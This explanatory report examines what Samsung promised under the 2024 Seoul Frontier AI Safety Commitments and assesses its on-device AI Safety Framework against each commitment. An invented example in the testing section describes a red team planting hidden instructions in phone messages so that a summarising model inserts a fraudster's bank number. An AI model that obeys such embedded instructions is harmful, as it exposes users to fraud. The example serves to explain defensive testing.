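# Samsung and the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments: what it signed, what it published, and what Korean law now requires

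## What Samsung signed in Seoul in May 2024

Samsung Electronics is one of twenty organisations that have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of eight voluntary promises about the most capable AI models. The British and Korean governments announced the Commitments on 21 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, a document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its AI models, before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In February 2025, Samsung published a five-page document about AI that runs on its consumer devices. Korea's general law on AI, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026 and makes some of what companies promised in Seoul a legal requirement.

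### The summit and the signatories

Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the Seoul meeting, the second of its kind. At the first, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union adopted a joint declaration on AI. On 21 May 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired a leaders' session by video, and on 22 May ministers met in person at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology in Seoul. Asia Business Daily noted in *JY Attending AI Seoul Summit* that the Seoul agenda added innovation and "inclusion", meaning a fair spread of AI's benefits, to Bletchley's focus on safety.

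Governments and companies signed separate documents. Ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration, a statement on international cooperation published in full by the Australian Government as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The Commitments were for organisations that build AI. Their central idea was that developers should publish safety protocols, which a few had been doing on their own initiative since September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a research non-profit that works on the safety of frontier models. In Seoul, a much more mixed group of companies promised to publish theirs by a set date.

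Sixteen organisations signed at the start. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists ten from North America (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The two Korean signatories were Samsung Electronics and Naver, which runs the country's largest web portal. The official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was updated on 7 February 2025 to add more organisations. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named the four newcomers as Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. They joined three days before the Paris summit opened, when the first sixteen were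 due to publish their frameworks. MLex described Nvidia as principally a hardware developer and mentioned Samsung alongside it. The two differ a little from the other signatories because both are better known for chips and devices than for models.

Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, spoke by video at the leaders' session. In remarks released by Samsung and quoted in Daum News' *Global leaders vow to promote safe, inclusive AI at Seoul summit* (2024), he said that "minimizing the misuse and maximizing the benefits of AI must be a global conversation" and promised that Samsung would cooperate on international standards. Asia Business Daily's longer account reports that he also spoke about low-power chips, training for young people and narrowing technological gaps between countries. Neither account reports him discussing risk thresholds or a framework, though Naver said it would publish its own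 framework the following month.

### What the text contains

The Commitments are about two pages long. A full copy is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI laws and policies. In the preamble, the signatories commit to develop and deploy their frontier AI "responsibly" and to show how they have done so by publishing a safety framework "focused on severe risks" in time for the Paris summit, a little under nine months after Seoul. They may change their approach as the science develops, provided they announce the change publicly and give their reasons.

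The signatories do not define "severe risk" or list any severe risks, so each company has to choose which ones its framework covers. In AI safety, the term usually means the possibility of very large harm, such as from a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or mount a major cyberattack, or one that escapes human control.

Before the numbered commitments, the document lists current best practices that the signatories also affirm. They agree to test their frontier models for severe and novel threats by trying to break them, and to have outsiders do the same (red teaming). They also agree to work toward sharing information and to protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff. Weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, so anyone who copies them has the model. Other practices are to reward outsiders who find and report flaws, give users a way to tell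 whether sound or images come from AI, and publish their models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. The last two practices, researching risks to society and using frontier AI to address the world's great problems, are less specific.

The eight commitments are grouped under three outcomes. Five fall under the first, which is that organisations identify, assess and manage risks effectively.

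Under Commitment I, signatories assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it, and how well the safeguards work. They should also consider results from outside evaluators and from their home government. For Samsung, that is the Korean government under the text's definition, because the company has its headquarters in Korea.

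Under commitment II, each signatory sets risk thresholds, levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". It then checks whether a model has crossed a threshold and monitors how close it is to doing so. A company can define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting of use, or a mix of these. It should take advice from trusted outsiders, explain how it arrived at the level, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and word the threshold so that someone can tell whether a model has breached it. Commitments I–V would mean little without this last requirement. For example, "We will avoid unacceptable harm" is not a threshold, because no test result could show that a model had crossed it.

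Under Commitment III, signatories describe the safeguards that will keep risks within those levels, such as changes to a model's behaviour or tighter security around its weights. Under Commitment IV, they set out in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. They continue developing or deploying it only if they judge that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below the threshold, and they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can bring the risk below it.

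Suppose a developer has decided that a model must not give an untrained person substantial help toward a biological weapon. It tests a new model and finds that the model does give such help. It doesn't have to stop yet, because the threshold applies to the risk that remains after mitigation. The developer trains the model to refuse, adds filters, and tests again. If the model no longer gives such help, the developer may release it. If testers can still get the help and no further safeguard works, the developer has promised to stop developing the model and not to release it. The developer judges its own model at each step. The promise applies to any severe risk for which a company has set a threshold, so the Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* described it too narrowly as a promise about AI that humans cannot control.

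Under Commitment V, the last in the first group, companies agree to keep investing in the work set out in the first four commitments, and to contribute to standards and science on AI risk and take them into account.

The second outcome, accountability, has one commitment, VI. The signatories agree to keep reviewing their internal governance and to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry out I to V.

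The third outcome is transparency toward outsiders. Under Commitment VII, a company publicly discloses how it has implemented the first six commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit for society. It should still share what it cannot publish with trusted parties, including its home government. Under Commitment VIII, it explains "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public are involved in assessing its models' risks, its framework and its adherence to that framework. Because of the words "if at all", a company that involves no outsiders could satisfy VIII by saying so.

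Some of the commitments are more hedged than others. "As appropriate" occurs four times, mostly in passages about outside evaluators and governments, and much of the detail on thresholds is worded with "should". The promise to halt has neither hedge, but it depends on a threshold the company sets itself, so a company that sets a vague threshold, or none, has little obligation to halt.

### Frontier models only

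At the end of the text, the signatories define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This definition limits the whole text, because all references to AI models or systems "pertain to frontier AI models or systems only".

The definition sets no threshold for computing power or test scores, and what it covers changes as the best models improve. A model that matched the best in May 2024 would be far behind today, and its maker could reasonably treat it as outside the Commitments without having changed it. If a company signs while its models trail the leaders, then on a strict reading commitments I to V apply to none of its models. The preamble's promise to publish a framework is also about how the company handles frontier AI, though it seems firmer because every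 signatory made it by name and with a date. How much Samsung committed itself to therefore depends largely on whether any Samsung model has ever met the definition.

The text has no enforcement provisions. It contains no penalties, no body to check the frameworks, no complaints procedure and no way to remove a company from the list. The only date in it is that of the French summit. Supporters were open about these limits from the start. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models, but added in the UK government's announcement that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany a voluntary commitment. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, saw the Commitments as a foundation for domestic regulation. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research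 organisation in Oxford, expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. That seems a fair account of what a voluntary text can do, provided the frameworks are concrete enough to judge. His colleague Markus Anderljung was more pessimistic, telling the Taipei Times it was a "really, really big problem" that regulators struggle to understand and manage AI while the industry moves so fast.

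### The Seoul AI Business Pledge

On 22 May, a day after signing the Commitments, Samsung signed the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which is easy to confuse with them. Fourteen companies announced the pledge at the Global AI Forum, a side event of the summit. Eight of them had also signed the Commitments: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and Samsung. The other six were Adobe, Salesforce and four Korean companies, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, KT and Kakao. The annex in "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) also lists Cisco, which joined that August.

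The Pledge has three parts, matching the summit's three themes. The first, on responsible development, is closest to the Commitments. Companies commit to internal governance and risk management policies under which they look for vulnerabilities, use the results of their own evaluations in their work, consider evaluations by bodies such as a national AI safety institute "where appropriate", and monitor and respond to safety incidents. They will also work on watermarks and similar methods so that users can recognise AI-generated content. In the second part, they promise to keep investing in state-of-the-art models, work with small firms and start-ups, and train people through programmes such as internships. In the third, on access, they promise to support government efforts to share computing power and data more evenly, and to offer AI services for people who might otherwise miss out on the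 technology.

The Pledge contains no risk threshold, promise to halt a model, or deadline for a framework. A large technology firm with a compliance department could keep it by doing roughly what it already does. The Korea Times reported that Lee Jong-ho, the minister of science and ICT, called it a voluntary commitment to "responsible AI development and benefit-sharing". Most of the document is about benefit-sharing.

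The Pledge still goes further than the Commitments in two respects. The Commitments have no equivalent of its line about responding to safety incidents. And the Pledge covers AI in general, not only frontier AI, so it clearly applies to the translation feature on a Samsung phone, while the Commitments may not. In the Pledge, the companies also "recognize" the Commitments and say they will work in line with them. LG AI Research, SK Telecom, KT and Kakao thus acknowledged the stricter text without signing it.

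### The AI that Samsung makes

At the time of the summit, Samsung had its own family of generative AI models, called Gauss. The first version, from November 2023, had separate models for language, code and images, and Samsung's employees were its first users, according to The Decoder's *Samsung has a large language model too and it's called Gauss*. Six months after Seoul, Samsung (2024) announced Gauss2 in three versions: Compact for devices, Balanced, and Supreme, which saves computation by activating only the parts of the model that suit a task. The company compared the larger two with leading open-source models but gave no parameter counts. It described mostly internal uses, including a coding assistant used by about 60% of the software developers in its consumer-device division. In a disclosure of 1 January 2026, Samsung (2026) said it had trained its models on about one trillion "data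 points", without defining the unit, and listed on-device uses such as translation, image editing and summaries. The disclosure leaves out third parties' models, although Google's Gemini largely powers the Galaxy AI features on Samsung's phones. Those features had reached about 400 million devices by the end of 2025, and Samsung planned to bring them to 800 million in 2026, according to Reuters' *Samsung to double AI mobile devices to 800m units this year* (2026). Samsung's device division has also adopted ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude for its staff after a pilot with 2,500 people, according to Herald Business's *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday*. The company had banned outside chatbots in May 2023, after employees reportedly typed sensitive data into ChatGPT.

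Samsung may be developing more advanced models of its own. According to a summary of Machine Heart's *Samsung’s Bold Move from Foundation Models to Physical AI*, a task force called "AI Model TF" was formed in 2025 under the group's chief technology officer to build advanced foundation models, and Samsung has tens of thousands of the processors used for training. Samsung does not appear to have announced the task force. The three papers that the summary attributes to it are modest in scale, and none presents a large model that Samsung trained. *MeKi* (2026) presents a method for keeping part of a model's knowledge in a phone's storage, which lets a model of 1.7 billion parameters rival one of 4 billion. The experiments in *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) start from Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *LiveClawBench* (2026), by researchers at Samsung Research in Beijing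 and three universities, is a set of 134 test cases for AI assistants.

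## What Samsung's AI Safety Framework says

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is undated and five pages long, including one diagram. Samsung's web page *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*, last updated on 26 June 2026, places the Framework's announcement around the Paris summit of February 2025. METR's records are consistent with this. Its March 2025 survey links to the Framework in a footnote, and its online index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, mentioned the Framework before Nvidia had published its own. None of these sources gives the exact day, so Samsung may have published the Framework shortly before or after the summit opened on 10 February.

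Samsung writes on its web page that it "fulfilled its commitments under the Seoul AI Business Pledge", and counts the announcement of the Framework as part of that. But the request for a framework is in the Commitments, not the Pledge, and Samsung doesn't mention the Commitments on the page. This may be a mix-up, but anyone relying on the page would compare the Framework with the wrong text.

Samsung does not appear to have revised the Framework since, and still refers to it on the June 2026 page. There seems to be no Korean version, although the company's ethics principles exist in Korean as *AI 윤리원칙*.

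### AI on the device

Samsung wrote the Framework for consumer electronics with on-device AI, meaning AI that runs on the phone, television or appliance itself rather than on a remote server. The company says safety matters in these products because of users' privacy, system reliability and the risk of malicious attacks. It also wants to keep users' trust and comply with international standards, which it doesn't name.

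Samsung's *The Technologies Bringing Cloud-Level Intelligence to On-Device AI* (2025) explains that on-device models must be small because they work under strict limits on memory and computing power. A large model trained on servers therefore needs converting before it will run on a phone's chip. Samsung says the conversion tools it offers chip customers use quantization, which means storing a model's numbers less precisely so that they take up less space. This can change the model's answers a little, so a model could pass a safety test on a server and then behave differently on the phone. Samsung doesn't specify in the Framework which version testers use.

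The Framework's scope is also unclear. Samsung combines AI on the device with AI in the cloud, keeping personal data on the device where possible and using the cloud for more speed or scale, according to The Mainstream's *Samsung outlines privacy first approach as AI expands across its devices*. The Framework does not mention the cloud. Samsung promises a safety assessment for "each AI model", which could mean every model it makes or only those that run on a device. If it means only those on a device, the Framework probably does not cover the two larger, more capable versions of Gauss2. Samsung also does not say whether it tests other companies' models, such as Gemini, before putting them on its phones.

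Because the framework's scope is narrow, METR left Samsung out of the list of published company policies in its index and noted separately that the company had published an "on-device AI Safety Framework".

### Records of data and models

Samsung divides its safety work into two processes. The first, data and model governance, is mostly record-keeping and begins before there is a model to test.

New data goes through four stages. Staff first plan what data they need, identify its characteristics, and assess its quality and risks. They then monitor the acquisition closely. Next, they verify the data and record information about it, and finally they register it. Assessing risk first makes sense because leaving out a doubtful dataset is much easier than removing its influence from a trained model.

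Once a dataset is registered, Samsung tracks it with a data card, a standard record of its source and contents. Samsung stated in its January 2026 disclosure that its datasets include material licensed or bought from third parties, and that some may include personal information or aggregated information about consumers. The cards might therefore have to cover what a licence permits and whether anyone has removed the personal details, since people who work with the data later need to know both.

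Models have a similar record, called a model card, which describes how developers built and tested a model. Samsung uses model cards and evaluations to find and reduce a particular model's risks. Staff also keep a checklist of safety principles and assess the model's fairness, transparency and accountability.

These are Samsung's three AI ethics principles, which it defines on another page. Fairness covers human rights, unfair bias and accessibility. Under transparency, Samsung promises to tell users when they are dealing with AI, explain the AI as far as technically feasible, and protect personal data. Accountability covers social responsibility, safety and security, including protection against hacking. The Framework doesn't include the checklist. If the checklist follows these definitions, most of its questions are probably about how a model treats its users, with fewer about what a user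 could do with the model.

Samsung is more specific about data bias on its ethics page. It says that staff use a self-diagnosis checklist to look for biased content about, for example, race, gender or age, and that they discard any data containing it. Almost any large collection of text from the internet contains some biased content, so staff presumably remove individual passages rather than whole datasets.

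Samsung presents both kinds of card as tools for managing its own work and doesn't promise to publish any.

### The four phases of testing

The second process, safety evaluation and red teaming, is the most detailed part of the Framework. Testers run a model on public safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, to measure toxicity (such as insulting or hateful output), bias, truthfulness and overall reliability. A red team also attacks the model. Testers can compare benchmark scores between models, but the scores cover only problems that the benchmark's makers thought of. A red team can look for new problems, though what it finds depends on its members' skill and time.

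Both kinds of test go through the same four phases. Samsung based these phases on its existing security development life cycle, the process a company uses to check for security flaws while it develops a product.

Testers and developers first meet to work out how someone might attack the model or how it might fail. They then write a plan that sets the goals and scope of the tests, the risks to look for, and the resources they need.

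In the analysis and design stage, the testers turn this plan into tests. They assess the model's risks in more detail and work out what the evaluation has to cover. They then choose benchmark datasets and "reference AI models" to compare with the new one. The red team studies the system and its security requirements, identifies likely routes of attack, and designs hostile tests.

During evaluation and testing, testers assess the new model and compare it with the reference models. The red team works in a separate environment so that its attacks can't disturb systems in use. Some tests are manual and others are automated. The testers send interim reports to the developers for feedback, and the two groups address any mismatch between the tests' goals and results. The feedback is useful because testers can misunderstand what a model is for, but it also lets developers dispute an unwelcome result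 before it reaches the final report. Samsung doesn't explain who settles disagreements.

The last phase, operation and maintenance, starts from the final validation reports. The evaluation team plans a re-assessment to check that the developers have fixed the problems. Before the re-assessment, the development team adopts the remedy it finds most appropriate. Samsung's two examples are retraining the model and choosing a safer model to deploy.

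The second example implies that at least some of this happens before release. But "operation and maintenance" usually refers to a product already in use, and Samsung never specifies where in the process a model goes on sale, so it is unclear whether a phone could ship while a re-assessment is pending.

### An invented example

One example is a model that summarises messages on a phone. The case and its figures are invented, and Samsung's actual practice may be quite different.

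The developers trained the model on licensed news articles and artificial conversations. The data card for the articles lists the publisher, the languages, the licence terms and the removal of private phone numbers. The model card lists the model's size, training data and purpose, which is to summarise text in Korean and English.

At the planning meeting, a developer points out that the model will read messages from strangers. A fraudster could hide an instruction to the model in a message, so that the summary includes a false bank number for the user to call. The model could also drop the word "not" from a message about a hospital appointment, or turn a polite text into a rude summary. The plan covers all three problems but leaves out images, which this model can't read.

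In the second phase, the testers choose one public benchmark for toxicity and another for summary accuracy. They use the model on last year's phone and an open model of similar size as reference models. The red team writes 400 messages with hidden instructions.

In the first results, the new model makes a false statement in 3% of its summaries, compared with 5% for last year's model, and neither has a problem with rudeness. But 40 of the 400 hostile messages succeed against the new model. After reading the interim report, the developers object that ten of the 40 are ordinary advertisements, which the model summarised correctly. The testers withdraw those ten, leaving 30 successes in 390 attempts, or about 8%, compared with 2% against last year's model.

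After the final report, the developers could put last year's model on the new phone, which would be safer against fraud but would make more mistakes. Instead, they retrain the new model on examples of hostile messages. At the re-assessment, four of the 390 attacks still succeed, about 1%.

The testers and developers have followed the Framework so far, but it gives them no way to decide whether the phone can go on sale. The new model would pass if it only had to do better than last year's, but fail if no attack were allowed to succeed. The percentage is also a poor guide to the possible harm, because every phone of that type runs a copy of the same model, and an attack that works on one copy will probably work on the others. Samsung would then have to fix the model by updating the software on each phone, whereas a company can immediately change a model that runs on its own servers. The Framework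 has no separate procedure for this, even though it is about on-device AI.

### Who runs the process

Samsung also lists four "key components" that support the two processes and describes each in a sentence or two. The first, models and systems, includes periodic evaluation throughout a model's development and life, though Samsung gives no interval. The second is a data platform, with measures for securing and managing data used in training and deployment. The third is a set of tools for monitoring, evaluating and operating models safely. The fourth, AI governance, consists of internal policies on the use and control of data and models. Much of this overlaps with the two processes themselves.

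An operational team monitors how Samsung carries out the Framework. The AI Strategy Team works with other departments to manage data, model life cycles and safety processes, and updates the processes in response to laws and regulations. Samsung doesn't make clear whether these are the same team. The AI Strategy Team also belongs to the AI Governance Council, an internal oversight body that doesn't appear in the Framework.

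Samsung's AI Safety Framework does not name anyone who can block a release. The evaluation team reports problems and plans new tests, the development team chooses the remedy, and the AI Strategy Team manages the process. One of these teams or a senior executive may well be able to stop a model. Samsung releases new phones every year, so it must have some way of deciding, but the framework does not describe it. The framework also does not explain what happens if a model fails its re-assessment.

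### Benchmarks, scores and results

Samsung does not name the benchmarks it uses or give a passing score for any of them. Some secrecy about testing is reasonable, since publishing a collection of successful attacks would help attackers, but there is much less reason to withhold the benchmarks, which Samsung itself describes as public. The models run on devices that anyone can buy, so outside researchers who knew the benchmarks and passing scores could try to repeat some of the tests.

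The Framework sets no passing score, so its evaluations depend heavily on comparison with reference models. Samsung doesn't name those models either, which matters because almost any model looks safe next to a bad enough one. The Framework also contains no test results for Gauss or any other model, and no example of Samsung retraining or replacing a model after a bad evaluation. The procedure is sensible and similar to ordinary security testing, but readers have to trust that Samsung follows it and that it catches problems.

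The framework is equally general about risks. It introduces toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability with "such as", so Samsung may test for others. Samsung's June 2026 ethics page lists somewhat different risks for generative AI: attempts to make a model malfunction, misuse of its output, leaks of personal information, harmful content, bias and "dangerous information". "Dangerous information" could include instructions for making a weapon, but Samsung doesn't define the term or set a threshold for how much help of this kind is too much.

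## How the framework measures against the eight commitments

Samsung's framework partly meets five of the eight commitments and fully meets none. It contains nothing that would satisfy the other three: II (thresholds), IV (halting a model) and VIII (the role of outsiders). The verdicts in the table apply only if the Commitments cover Samsung's models, which is open to dispute. They are also based only on what Samsung has published, and the company may do more in practice.

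| Promise | What Samsung has published | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble: a framework on severe risks by the Paris summit | Five pages on the safety of on-device AI, from around the time of the summit | Partly kept: about on time, but on another subject |
| I: assess risks throughout a model's life | A safety assessment for each model, periodic evaluation, a red team | Partly kept: regular testing, but for everyday harms and with no outside evaluators |
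| II: set thresholds for intolerable risk | Comparison with unnamed reference models | Not kept: no threshold and no example of an intolerable risk |
| III: explain safeguards, including security for unreleased weights | Retraining or a safer model as remedies, and security for data | Partly kept: a way to choose remedies, but nothing on weights |
| IV: plan for a breached threshold, and halt if safeguards fail | Re-assessment after a fix | Not kept: no condition under which Samsung must stop |
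| V: keep improving, and contribute to standards | Work in Korean and international standards groups | Partly kept: nothing on getting better at setting thresholds |
| VI: assign roles and resources | An operational team and the AI Strategy Team | Partly kept: nobody has a stated power to block a release |
| VII: be open about implementation | A general account of the process | Partly kept: no results |
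| VIII: explain the part outsiders play, if any | General remarks about cooperation | Not kept: nothing on outsiders checking models or the framework |

### Everyday harms and severe ones

Samsung does best on Commitment I, because it plans to evaluate its models repeatedly. Re-assessing them also shows whether a fix has worked, which is close to considering how effective its safeguards are, as the Commitments call for.

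The tests' weakness is that they may not look for the kind of help that creates severe risks. A model could pass a toxicity benchmark and still explain, in inoffensive language, how to grow a pathogen. Samsung's red team might look for that kind of help, but Samsung describes the team's job as simulating security threats so that the company can strengthen a model's defences. That job mostly concerns attacks on the model, while severe risks more often come from people misusing it.

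Samsung doesn't mention outside evaluators or the Korean government either, though the government had little to offer. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reported in August that Korea has no procedure for checking AI models before release. The country's AI Safety Institute had evaluated 42 models, all after release. Samsung could still have hired private testers, but the commitments ask for outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so this omission seems less serious than the lack of any test for dangerous capabilities.

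### Thresholds

Microsoft's framework, which METR quotes, shows how another signatory applies Commitment II. It sorts models into four levels of risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model is "high" if, for example, it gives meaningful help toward a known weapon to someone with a moderate scientific education. Testers can check this by giving people with that background a safe stand-in task, with and without the model, and comparing how they do. People could disagree about what counts as "meaningful", but a result could show that a model had reached that level.

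The closest thing to a threshold in Samsung's document is its comparison with reference models. A rule such as "no worse than last year's model" might count as a threshold, but Samsung hasn't adopted one. A relative rule would also have a known problem, which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management. Several developers measure their risks against their competitors' risks, and if they all do so, standards can slip across the industry without anyone breaking a promise.

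Samsung is not the only company that falls short here. METR studied twelve policies and found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in all but Naver's, Cohere's and Nvidia's. Stelling and colleagues gave every company less than 25% for defining how much risk it will accept. But all twelve policies name the serious harms they cover. Cohere also explains that it leaves out self-replicating AI and nuclear and radiological risks because it considers the research on them too immature. That reasoning is open to dispute, but Samsung's framework contains no argument about severe risk.

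### Safeguards and unreleased weights

Samsung's cycle of fixes and re-assessments covers part of Commitment III, on safeguards, but Samsung doesn't specify how low a fix must bring the risk.

The framework doesn't mention model weights. Samsung promises to secure "data used in training and deploying AI models", which most readers would take to mean datasets because the sentence describes a data platform, though a generous reader could stretch it to include weights. Of the twelve policies in METR's study, only Naver's doesn't cover the security of weights. Samsung is a chip maker with valuable designs to protect, so it presumably guards its models too. If it does, the gap is only in the document, and Samsung could close it by adding a paragraph.

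For on-device AI, securing model weights before launch only delays their extraction. Once a phone goes on sale, every unit contains the weights, and a skilled attacker might extract them and retrain the model to drop its refusals. Testing before release is therefore more important for these models, and testers should assume that someone will remove the safeguards. Samsung's larger models run on servers and can stay there, so an outsider would mainly have to steal the weights to get them. Securing unreleased weights would help most with these larger models, but the framework may not cover them.

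### Halting a model

Samsung's closest equivalent to Commitment IV's promise to halt is the option of "selecting a more safe model to deploy". A team that takes this option in effect shelves the riskier model, so Samsung accepts that a safety problem can keep a model out of a product.

Samsung lets the team that built a model consider shelving it as one possible remedy, but Commitment IV requires the company to shelve it if nothing else works. Samsung also says nothing about halting development. This hardly matters for a small summarising model, but it would matter for a model that was dangerous before release, because thieves could copy it or staff could misuse it.

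METR counted nine policies with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. The counts date from December 2025 and may have changed. For example, they include version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use tentative phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including a pause. Samsung has not promised to halt development or deployment, even in tentative terms.

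### Standards, responsibilities and openness

The evidence for Commitment V comes from Samsung's web page on AI ethics. Samsung takes part in the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, and in a forum on industrial AI standards led by the Korean government. This fits the promise to contribute to standards. The commitment also asks companies to keep improving how they assess risks and define thresholds, but Samsung has no thresholds to improve.

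On Commitment VI, Samsung names the teams that run the process but does not identify who makes the final decisions. This failing was common among the twelve companies in the SaferAI study, where the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was 0% and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

Commitment VII's exceptions for commercial secrets and risky details don't seem to explain the complete absence of results. *Digital platforms*, from Ranking Digital Rights, which assesses technology companies' respect for their users' rights, makes a similar complaint. It credits Samsung with updating its AI ethics principles but reports no evidence of operational policies on how the company develops and uses algorithms. That assessment is undated and may be older than the framework, which would count as some evidence of such policies. Samsung may also share more with the Korean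 government in private, as Commitment VII allows.

Commitment VIII would have been the easiest to keep, since one sentence admitting that no outsider assesses Samsung's models would have been enough. The framework has no such sentence. Samsung says on its ethics page that it collaborates with universities, civil society and governments "through participation in AI summits", but attending a summit does not involve outsiders in assessing its models.

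### Outside assessments

Three organisations have checked whether the signatories met their commitments, but none has published an easy-to-find, detailed assessment of Samsung's framework.

METR keeps an index of published policies, which it doesn't grade, and warns that listing a document is not an endorsement. An earlier copy of the index lists eleven policies and counts Nvidia among the signatories that had published nothing. A later copy lists twelve, because Nvidia had since published its own. Six signatories still have no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two of the twenty signatories are IBM and Samsung. METR writes that IBM has summarised its existing AI governance without publishing a framework for severe risks. Its note on Samsung is the same in both copies. METR evidently regards Samsung's document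 as something other than what the Commitments asked for, but it doesn't list Samsung among the companies that published nothing.

METR's December 2025 study compares the same twelve policies, quoting the relevant passages and recording which of nine common elements each policy contains. All twelve include deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a plan for updates. Samsung's framework has some version of all three, though its safeguards aren't directed at dangerous capabilities. It also provides for periodic evaluation but sets no timetable. It lacks the other five elements: capability thresholds, security for model weights, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, and efforts to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing.

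The Midas Project, a US watchdog group, was harsher. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker graded the sixteen original signatories on whether they had kept the promise by 10 February 2025. In a press release nine days later, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every component. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was a B-, for Anthropic. The group considered the risk thresholds vague and incomplete even at companies with detailed policies, such as OpenAI and Microsoft.

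The press release doesn't include Samsung's grade and refers readers to the tracker's website for individual ratings. The grade doesn't seem to be published anywhere else. Of the original sixteen companies, METR's index lists four that published nothing. Adding IBM and Samsung makes six, which matches the number of Fs, so the Fs may have gone to these companies. But this is only a guess, because METR and The Midas Project judged different things at different times.

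The SaferAI study is the most thorough of the three. It scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it. Totals range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%, and Naver received 10%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. The researchers took the documents at face value, so a company that does a lot but writes down little would score badly. The study discloses that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

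Samsung has no score. The researchers say they assessed the companies that "fulfilled their commitments to publish safety frameworks", and list twelve. A footnote names the six that have published nothing "despite their commitments". Oddly, IBM and Samsung are in neither group, and the researchers don't explain why. Most likely, they took the list from METR's index, which they cite. If included, Samsung's document would probably have scored near the bottom, with little or no credit for thresholds and some for assigning roles.

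None of these counts seems to have changed in Samsung's favour in 2026. A revised version of the SaferAI study, which mentions events of February 2026, still covers twelve companies. In July NAVER, the other Korean signatory, replaced its document with a second edition, *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026).

Meanwhile, the definition of a safety framework has become more exact. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier safety policy as a developer's advance commitment to safety measures that apply once a model crosses a specific threshold of dangerous capability. Samsung's document doesn't fit that definition. The paper also describes a California law, in force since 1 January 2026, that requires large frontier developers to publish a framework on catastrophic risks and follow it. That law could apply to Samsung only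 if the company had a frontier model.

### Samsung's claim of fulfilment

Samsung gives a more favourable account, claiming on its ethics page that it has fulfilled the Seoul AI Business Pledge. The claim is partly reasonable, because the framework describes the kind of internal governance and testing set out in the Pledge.

The framework doesn't cover the whole Pledge. TRT World's *Top AI firms pledge 'responsible' tech development* quotes a promise to "enable robust evaluations of capabilities and safety", but Samsung describes only safety tests. The Pledge also includes marking AI-generated content, helping small firms and widening access to AI. Samsung may well do these things, but readers can't tell from a document about safety tests.

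The larger problem is that the Commitments, not the Pledge, set the deadline. Samsung may have used "Seoul AI Business Pledge" as a loose name for everything it signed that week. If the choice was deliberate, it let Samsung report success against the easier text. Even then, the companies behind the Pledge promised to work in line with the Commitments, so fulfilling the Pledge would not exempt Samsung from being measured against the Commitments.

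On the page, Samsung claims neither that it has kept the Commitments nor that they don't apply to it, though the second claim would have been its best defence.

### A signatory without a frontier model

That defence would start with the fact that the Commitments cover only frontier models. Samsung probably has none, since it compared even the larger versions of Gauss2 with open-source models, and its phone models have to be small. A threshold for help with biological weapons would be of little use for a model that struggles to summarise a long email. The strongest AI on Samsung's phones is Google's, and Google has its own framework with thresholds for severe risks. On this view, Samsung sensibly wrote about the safety problems its products have.

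The defence might even free Samsung from the promise to publish a framework by the Paris summit. In the preamble, as AGORA reproduces it, the signatories promise to develop their frontier models responsibly and to "demonstrate how they have achieved this" by publishing a framework. On a literal reading, a company with no frontier models has nothing to demonstrate.

A more natural reading is that Samsung meant to promise something, and in May 2024 it could only have promised to explain how it would handle severe risks if its models became capable enough. If the promise applied to nothing Samsung made or planned to make, the only reason to sign was publicity. The Midas Project was worried about this when it warned against companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" without keeping them.

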